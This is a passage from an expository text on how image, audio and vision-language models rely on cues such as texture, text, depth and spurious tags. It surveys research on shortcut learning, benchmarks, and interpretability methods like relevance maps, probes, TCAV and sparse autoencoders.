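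Suppose the image has the larger weight, with *β*_V = 1.2 and *β*_T = 0.8, and the model has no initial preference. If *e*_T = 4 and *e*_V = −2.5, then

*s* = 0.8 × 4 + 1.2 × (−2.5) = 0.2,

which gives the text's answer a probability of about 55%. The model follows the text because the passage is stronger evidence, even though it gives images more weight. If replacing words halves *e*_T to 2, *s* becomes −1.4, and the probability falls to about 20%.

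The researchers fitted the two weights to cases in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict preferences when both were degraded. The equation explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3. A rule that followed only the more confident source explained 45% to 61%. Letting the influence of one source depend on the other barely improved the predictions, so adding the two influences seems to be enough.

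People also combine sight, sound and touch according to how reliable each is, sometimes with a bias towards one sense. If models do something similar, one that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may be combining weak visual evidence with a strong expectation, which is sensible because five-legged dogs are rare. The study tested conflicts between images and passages, though, so it does not show that the same weights explain miscounted legs.

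Other experiments suggest that models adjust too little to how reliable each cue is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that six models ranked cues correctly by reliability. But when a cue's reliability changed, the models changed the weight they gave it only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) applied a similar additive rule to newer models' answers about odd images. Image quality had a statistically clear influence on the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Prior expectations had a statistically clear influence only on GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and not in every version of the analysis. The researchers mostly estimated those expectations from other models, which may have hidden some of the expectations' effect.

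### Misreading depth and slant

A model can weigh its evidence sensibly and still be wrong if it misreads the picture. Dan (2026) tested this in *CueClash* with computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks on a flat floor. In one scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects is 60, so the cube looks too big to fit through. It looks that way only because it is closer to the camera. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so it would fit.

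The benchmark covers five relations: which object is closer, which is taller, whether two touch, whether one is between two others, and whether one fits through a gap. For each, a simple measurement of the flat picture gives the right answer in exactly half the cases. The measure of reliance is

shortcut gap = accuracy when the picture cue is right − accuracy when it is wrong.

At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue was right than when it was wrong. On the medium difficulty level, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 96.0% of the time with a right cue and 61.0% with a wrong one.

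Some of the gap comes from harder scenes. For example, in every "touching" case with a misleading cue, another object hid the point of contact. Without the "touching" and "between" cases, the gaps were 7 to 29 points. High reasoning effort narrowed the gap on the "fits" questions for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did not close it.

The models answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly when given floor coordinates and definitions, so they could reason about the relations but had difficulty recovering the layout from the picture. When they drew overhead maps of the scenes, GPT-5.5's maps stayed close to the flat picture, while Opus 5.5's corrected for depth about as much as people do in real scenes. This failure is closer to texture bias than the counting errors are, because the misleading cue is a measurable property of the image.

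Texture can also be the right cue, as when the dots on a surface reveal its slant by looking smaller and closer together with distance. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed models folded surfaces covered in dots and asked for the angle of slant. People underestimate such angles, judging a 50° slant to be about 28°, but their answers rise with the true angle. The models' answers clustered at a few values, such as 0° and 45°, whatever the surface. The models also did no better than chance at telling a ridge from a valley.

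A simple readout trained on the vision part of several models could estimate the slant, so that part contained the information. The models may have given round numbers because these are common in text. Training a small Qwen2.5-VL model on 2,000 of these images reduced its average error from 48.3° to 4.7°. It then distinguished ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time, compared with 86% for people. The tests used the same kind of surface as the training, so they do not show that the model could judge slant in photographs.

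### One try against sixteen

Current models answer most simple questions correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They kept questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and 58% include an image.

The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the answers they calculated accuracy on a single try and a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four variants in a group right on four tries each, with no mistakes in the 16 answers. The table shows the results for the five best models.

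| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The average on the stricter score is 85.8%. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is below all five models. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so these scores don't show that people are more reliable.

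Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In only 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models, sorted the errors. They suggest that prior expectations cause only a minority of current models' mistakes on such questions, although few of the exam's images were designed to conflict with those expectations.

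More reasoning also helps less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its stricter score by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbols but only 3.1 points on vision.

Single-try accuracy hides how the errors are distributed. If Gemini 4 Neon's 3.2% error rate applied independently to every answer, it would get all 16 right in only

0.968¹⁶ ≈ 59%

of groups. The actual figure was 85.8%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

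A high average can therefore hide a specific weakness. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant. Together, the models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three variants combined. A user who tried only the other three would probably conclude that the models could do the task.

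## Looking inside the model

To test a classifier from the outside, an experimenter has to choose which cue to change, and studying the model's internals can suggest cues to test. Such studies can support three different claims: that a certain part of the input mattered to the answer (localisation), that the model's activity contains information about a property (decodability), and that the answer depends on this information (causal use). Only causal use bears directly on whether a classifier uses a concept, because both requirements for concept use concern what changes the answer.

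### Which part of the input mattered

A relevance map, or heatmap, shows how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's score for a label. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents such maps for two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. Both did well on test photographs.

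For some pictures of horses, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were associated with horses.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* in the layer below contributed to its activity, then unit *i* receives

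*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and two units below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

This calculation divides up a score without changing the image, so the researchers also edited photographs to test the shortcut that the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag clearly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse", which confirmed that it relied on the tag.

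Few people would inspect thousands of maps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank them to the same size and used a program to group similar ones. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The grouping also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked at the maps. They had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

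Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image the classifier relied on. A highlight on a horse's flank could reflect the texture of its coat or the contour of its back, so these maps cannot show whether the classifier relies on texture or shape.

### Models trained without labels

Engineers often build classifiers on a general image model trained without labels, and a shortcut in the general model can then affect all of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts by explaining why a model represents two images as similar. If Φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that the model produces for image *x*, the similarity is

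*s* = Φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*′).

The researchers divided *s*, the similarity between two images, among pairs of regions, one from each image. In PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text printed on both. In CLIP, a logo in the corner contributed to the similarity between two garbage trucks. For photographs of fish, all the models responded mainly to people in the picture.

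To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's output. They then added a logo to every truck image, or kept only the fish images that contained people and rebalanced the classes.

| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on every image | Fish: original | Fish: images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive filters | 85.2% | 85.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
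| SimCLR, trained without labels | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, trained without labels | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results are the stronger evidence because only the logo changed. Removing the filters in one early layer of CLIP that responded most to text eliminated almost all of the loss without lowering the original accuracy. The fish test used a different selection of images, so part of the loss may come from harder photographs. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points.

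The medical example rests on little data. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP gave false alarms on 10 of the 25 test X-rays (40%) of uninfected patients from one of its two image collections, and on none from the other.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces are useful for that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match altered versions of the same image, including different crops, and a person in the centre often remains visible after cropping. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different images than the other two models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

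Another of their examples concerns factory inspection, where a program learns from pictures of faultless products and flags anything unusual. A simple detector that compared pixels relied partly on fine image noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, the noise disappeared and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the input during training and testing prevented most of this increase. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported shortcuts in detectors of this type.

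### Information that a model may not use

A probe, the small classifier that researchers train on a model's activity, usually has the form

*p*(property | *a*) = softmax(*Wa* + *b*),

where *a* is the activity of one layer and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A probe can succeed even if the model ignores the property, because the probe has its own weights *W* and learns its own task.

Probes can identify a property that a network does not use, as networks with random weights show most clearly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave an untrained AlexNet pictures of large letters made of small copies of another letter. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In another set of images, they identified an object's colour perfectly. The network had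 not learned to recognise anything, so it could not have been using these properties for a task.

After a network had learned to classify one property, such as shape, probes identified that property better than before. They identified properties irrelevant to the task less well than before, but still better than chance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could also identify irrelevant properties in language networks, even one that the researchers had distributed at random.

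Hermann and colleagues found with the conflict pictures that texture-biased networks also contain shape information. Their probes identified shape less accurately in the last layers, which suggests that the final steps of classification discard some of this information. A probe on an earlier layer can therefore overestimate how much shape information the network can use for its answer.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a network's activity encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They used pairs of images that had either the same shape or the same texture, and measured how strongly each unit's responses to the two images correlated. Of the 2,048 units in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50, they attributed 349 to shape and 692 to texture. Training on stylised images changed these figures to 536 and 477.

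The absolute numbers mean little, because the same analysis attributed 276 units to shape in BagNet-9, which cannot detect an outline. Most of the 349 "shape" units in ResNet-50 may therefore not represent outlines either. The difference in numbers between the two training methods is more informative.

Islam and colleagues also found that a network trained on stylised images could label a bird correctly even when a probe recovered only part of the bird's outline. A preference for shape therefore doesn't require a complete representation of it. Comparisons between layers need caution too, because the ranking of layers in speech models was partly due to silence in the recordings.

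### Concept directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV to measure whether a concept affects a model's score for a label:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's activity at one layer. The direction *v* perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept.
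3. For each image *x* of a class, such as zebras, calculate how the class score *h* would respond if the activity *a* moved slightly in that direction: *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.
4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images with *S*(*x*) > 0.
5. Repeat with other random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if the scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

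Unlike a probe, TCAV tests how a concept affects the model's answer, but it counts only the sign of the effect. If stripes raise the score in 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the result is 0.9 whether the increases are large or tiny.

The direction also depends on whatever the example images have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because the direction represented suits.

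To test TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. They measured how much each network relied on the picture itself by its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy.

Saliency maps show how sensitive a network's score is to each pixel. Fifty people looked at saliency maps of two of these networks and identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

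### Removing a feature

A more direct test removes information from the model's activity and checks whether the answer changes. If *v* has a length of 1, an experimenter can remove everything along that direction with

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*.

Removing CLIP's text-sensitive filters and switching off the attention heads that supplied a strawberry's usual colour were both tests of this general kind.

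Sparse autoencoders can supply directions to remove when nobody has chosen a concept beforehand. They convert a layer's activity *a* into features *h* and then reconstruct the activity from them:

*h* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*), and *â* = *Dh* + *c*.

Training makes *â* close to *a* while keeping few features active. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. People still have to work out what each feature represents. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that this is harder for some vision models than for others.

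In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to search three vision-language models for features that became active more often when a question concerned spatial relations. They then removed one feature at a time. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations fell by 6% to 31%, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%. Removing a feature associated with "right side of" caused the largest drop.

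The small effect on other questions makes it unlikely that the removal simply damaged the model. But the researchers tested each feature on the examples that activated it most, so the average effect on spatial questions is probably smaller.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the features respond to the spatial relation itself or to a cue in the flat picture that usually accompanies it, like the misleading sizes in *CueClash*. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the relation while keeping the cue constant, and check whether the features' activity changed.

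### Curves, heads and circuits

Some internal features respond to recognisable parts of objects. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) reported curve-detecting units in every vision model they had examined in detail. They also studied how these units respond to curves of different orientations and radii.

A circuit is a group of such units and the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described one in which detectors for dog heads facing particular directions feed into a detector that responds to a dog's head in any pose.

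The best evidence about mechanism comes from research on curve detection. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the weights of InceptionV1, a CNN made by Google, to work out how it detects curves. They then rebuilt that procedure as an artificial network. This is stronger evidence than a set of pictures that activate a unit, because the rebuilt network shows that the proposed mechanism can detect curves. Finding out how much the final labels depend on curves requires removing the detectors and measuring accuracy.

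These findings are compatible with a preference for texture. A network can detect a local shape such as a curve, or a part of an animal such as its head, and still ignore how the parts fit together, as VGG-19 apparently did with scrambled silhouettes.

A single unit can also respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes units that respond to both cars and dogs. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that some units that had seemed meaningless contributed to interpretable features.

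### Cues that the user does not know about

Most people can see the problem once a map highlights a source tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users who don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

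To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The model then had to reassign more than 85% of these images to the cue's class. A normal model had to reassign fewer than 10%.

They then compared four kinds of relevance map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the images contained the tag. The table gives each kind's similarity to the ideal map, where 1 means identical.

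| Kind of map | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dog breeds: model relies on tag | Dog breeds: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better than those of the model that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless removing the tag also changes the model's answer.

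None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It did not falsely indicate that normal models relied on the tag.

In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When they were not warned about possible shortcuts, people gave a model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV explanations, and the other medians stayed the same. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not reliably expose an unknown shortcut. The lower ratings suggest that explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

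One of their tests assumed that the user had only images without the cue. This is a hard test, because no map can highlight a tag that is not in the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a better chance of finding the source tags and the aeroplane padding, because both were present in the images they examined. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

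### Naming the sounds behind an answer

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tried to find shortcuts in sound classifiers without asking a person to guess the cue. They chose five target sounds from a collection of real recordings and paired each with a sound that sometimes accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the accompanying sound and another on target clips without it. Each classifier had to distinguish the same five target classes, with 500 clips per class.

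Recall in the table is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier detected and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. A classifier that never detected the target would score 0.5.

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
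| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Four of the classifiers trained with an accompanying sound did significantly worse without it. The largest fall in accuracy was 0.27, for liquid sounds. The clips from the other classes were the same in both tests, so the whole fall came from the target clips, and the share of liquid clips the classifier recognised must have fallen by about 54 percentage points. The dog classifier did not lose accuracy, so it apparently had not learned to use the clock sound in its training clips.

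However, the target clips with and without the accompanying sound were different recordings, and one set may have been harder. The bird classifier trained without wind also did 0.08 worse on clips without wind, so nearly half of the 0.18 fall for birds may not be due to a shortcut. The same comparison does not weaken the results for cars or liquids.

To find out what the classifiers relied on, the researchers proceeded as follows:

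1. They divided each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, masked different combinations of segments and recorded how the classifier's output changed.
2. They kept the most important tenth of the clip and silenced the rest.
3. Six audio-language models described what remained.
4. For each audio-language model, a language model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five recurring concepts.
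5. The researchers kept a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models had led to it.

| Target and accompanying sound | Concepts when trained without it | Concepts when trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Beep, applause, crowd noise, explosion | Laughter, applause |
| Dog and clock | Dog barking, animal sounds | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird and wind | Bird chirping | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
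| Car and male speech | Car engine, vehicle horn | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | Water flowing | Speaking, water splashing |

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts. It missed the wind, which it labelled "continuous sound", although one of the audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified it. The clock, which was present in the dog clips, is a useful control. The method did not name it, which agrees with the recall results.

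The other applause classifier's list does not include "laughter", but this would be better evidence if both classifiers' lists came from the same clips containing laughter. Clips without laughter could not have produced that concept.

The strangest concepts, "explosion" and "beep", came from the applause classifier trained without laughter. "Explosion" probably came from mishearing the dense noise of clapping. "Beep" may have come from music, which was in 15 of the 30 clips and could sound like a beep after the researchers silenced most of the recording. Bolaños and colleagues consider such unexpected concepts a strength, because they could reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. But "beep" may describe a sound that the editing created, and its appearance on the list does not show that music affected the classifier's answers.

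A concept on the list therefore still needs to be tested. One test is to add laughter to recordings without applause and check whether the classifier labels them "applause", just as pasting the source tag onto the image of the Ferrari made the image classifier label it "horse".

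## When human names for what a model does can be trusted

Engineers name a model's output classes ("dog"), researchers name its internal features ("dog-ear detector"), and companies and benchmark designers name its task ("recognises emotion"). Each name implies how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tested.

Calling a classifier's output "dog" implies that it will be high for a dog in a snowdrift and low for a cat in a dog basket. That prediction fails if the model relies on the basket. Engineers choose the name before training, so it reflects what they wanted the model to learn.

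Calling a feature a "dog-ear detector" implies that it responds to the ears of unfamiliar breeds but not to a dog whose ears are hidden. Researchers often choose such a name by looking at the images that activate the feature most. The name fails if those images share something else, such as brown fur, or if the feature also responds to unrelated things.

Saying that a speech model "recognises emotion" implies that it responds to the voice as well as the words. This description is inaccurate if the model's benchmark score comes mainly from the words.

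A name for what a network recognises can be right even when the names for its internal features are wrong, and vice versa. A network could recognise dogs reliably through features that nobody can describe, while one with a real ear detector could still label an image of an empty basket "dog".

### A warning from 1976

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers against naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. He called this habit "wishful mnemonics", and the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists it as one of the three main mistakes the paper describes. A researcher can check for it by replacing the name with a meaningless symbol and seeing whether the claim still looks justified.

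An essay in Read the Sequences repeats the example of a program that seems to contain knowledge about happiness because it includes IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073 makes the statement look much less impressive. The essay adds that nobody could recover the English names from the symbols alone.

People can recover the names of some of a trained classifier's unlabelled outputs by showing it thousands of photographs and seeing which ones produce the highest values. If an output is highest for dogs, that gives the name "dog" some support, but if every dog in the photographs stood on grass, "dog on grass" would fit just as well.

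### How well people can name features

In an older test of whether people understand a unit, participants saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues suspected that people could pass by elimination. Someone who saw corn among the weak images could reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responded to.

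A control test replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carried almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The original scores were 83% and 80%, which made the ResNet-50 seem easier to understand. But the ResNet-50's original score was only 23 points above its control score, while the transformer's was about 26 points above, so by this measure the transformer seems easier to understand.

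Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers and chose those that mattered most to the models' answers. Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activated a feature, along with nine photographs and heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described it in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

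In the table, "Fit" is the similarity, measured by CLIP, between people's descriptions and the relevant parts of the photographs. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Location score (chance: 50) | Fit (chance: 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
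| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models about the same size as ViT-B, but people found their features harder to locate and describe. People still located features much better than chance in every model, and did about as well with CLIP and DINOv3 as with ViT-S. The test photographs came from ImageNet, which may favour models trained to sort images into named categories.

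Confidence was a poor guide, since people were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were.

Features were easier to locate in models where they were active in small areas, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. A feature spread over a whole scene may have no short name. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy, and concluded that interpretability is independent of ability. Six models are too few to establish this. The correlations with accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, but with so few models a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.8 to be significant.

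### Checking a name with generated images

A name should predict what will activate a feature, so researchers can test it on new pictures. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of what a proposed name for a unit describes and measure how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed to fit the most activating photographs, but 26% of the generated beard pictures passed this test, compared with 98% of the curly coat pictures.

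For a ResNet-50, names from six earlier methods had average pass rates of 45% to 58%. Ordinary photographs pass 1% of the time by definition, so most of these names were probably related to what the units responded to. The new method's names averaged 86%.

That figure is the share of pictures that passed, not the share of names the method kept. The method discards names with below-average pass rates, then recalculates the average from the rest. Without this check, the method still averaged 73%, so much of its advantage came from other steps, such as leaving out units with no clear preference.

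*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) does report how many descriptions passed its test, although for models that predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. A language model described what the images that most activated a neuron had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. The researchers also adjusted each picture's position, size and angle. They counted a description as successful if its best picture activated the neuron more strongly than 95% of natural images did.

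By this standard, 96.1% of descriptions succeeded in both V1, an early stage of visual processing, and V4, a later one. Random images adjusted in the same way succeeded for only 8% to 9% of neurons. For descriptions of what suppresses a neuron, the success rate was 97.6% in V4 but 56.6% in V1. Many V1 neurons respond to edges with a particular angle and spacing, which are hard to specify in words, so some features may lack a good name even though they are regular.

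A fixed list of names can also omit the best one. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new names for a unit based on how strongly pictures of earlier names activated it. For one unit, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of units ended up with a name not on the original list.

All three methods have the same weakness because a generated picture contains more than the named thing. A picture of a curly coat usually shows a dog inside it, so a unit that responds to poodles' faces could be mistaken for a detector of curly coats. To address this, Zaigrajew and colleagues edited the named object out of photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activity to almost zero. However, the editing program sometimes left the object in place or added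 artifacts.

A name may also describe only a unit's strongest responses. With Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, the correlation between a unit's activity and how well its name fitted each photograph averaged only about 0.05 across whole datasets. The correlation is low partly because most photographs do not contain the named thing, but it still means the names predict little about a unit's response to a typical photograph.

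Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question. Ji and colleagues tested this by removing a ResNet-50 unit that responded mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A feature without a good name could be a by-product of the network's calculations or a real pattern that people cannot perceive. The philosopher Buckner discusses both possibilities in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020).

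An artefact, in Buckner's sense, is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Artefacts can be useful once people understand where they come from. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. Someone who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed.

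Other patterns are real but invisible to most people. For example, many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in one another's feathers that people with three kinds miss. Non-robust features, which small changes to an image can reverse, might be artefacts or real patterns like these.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", so the evidence alone does not explain why people expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive. Neural networks have no such history, and Buckner suggests that science might benefit from some of the unfamiliar features they find.

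Buckner recommends analysing the same data with many different networks to tell artefacts from real patterns. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of one design. But networks trained on the same X-rays could all learn the same hospital's metal token, so ruling out a spurious cue in the data requires data from another source.

One objection to relying on unnamed patterns is that nobody can foresee when they will stop working. Buckner replies that other virtues, such as precision and stability when conditions change, can make up for a lack of human understanding. This is a good defence of an output name. If a pattern that people can't see accompanies pneumonia at every hospital, it is right to name the output of a detector that uses it "pneumonia". But the reply doesn't justify a feature name, which is meant to tell people what the feature responds to.

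### Failing a test for another reason

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do in a particular situation. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop toys because of poor muscle control rather than ignorance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines.

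A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In one experiment that Firestone describes, researchers tested people and networks on small image patches chosen for people. People's accuracy collapsed when the patches shrank to a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to show a fundamentally different process. When other researchers chose patches that suited the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

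The human standard can be unfair too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of human ability. Firestone explains that people may compare a machine in unfavourable conditions with an imagined skilled person in good ones.

Firestone also argues that CNNs could classify by shape but had not needed to, since they did so after training on stylised images. This shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, but it doesn't show that the original network already could, because retraining changed the weights. A hospital or carmaker would be using one particular set of weights. The distinction matters more to the engineer, who has to decide whether new training data would be enough or the design has to change.

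Some models fail even when the test is fair. Firestone cites nine CNNs that performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People could learn one of these problems from six examples, while the best CNN remained near chance after a million. The images were simple and the answers were the same for people and machines, so this is good evidence that those CNNs lacked the ability, though newer models may have it.

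### Good predictions from different mechanisms

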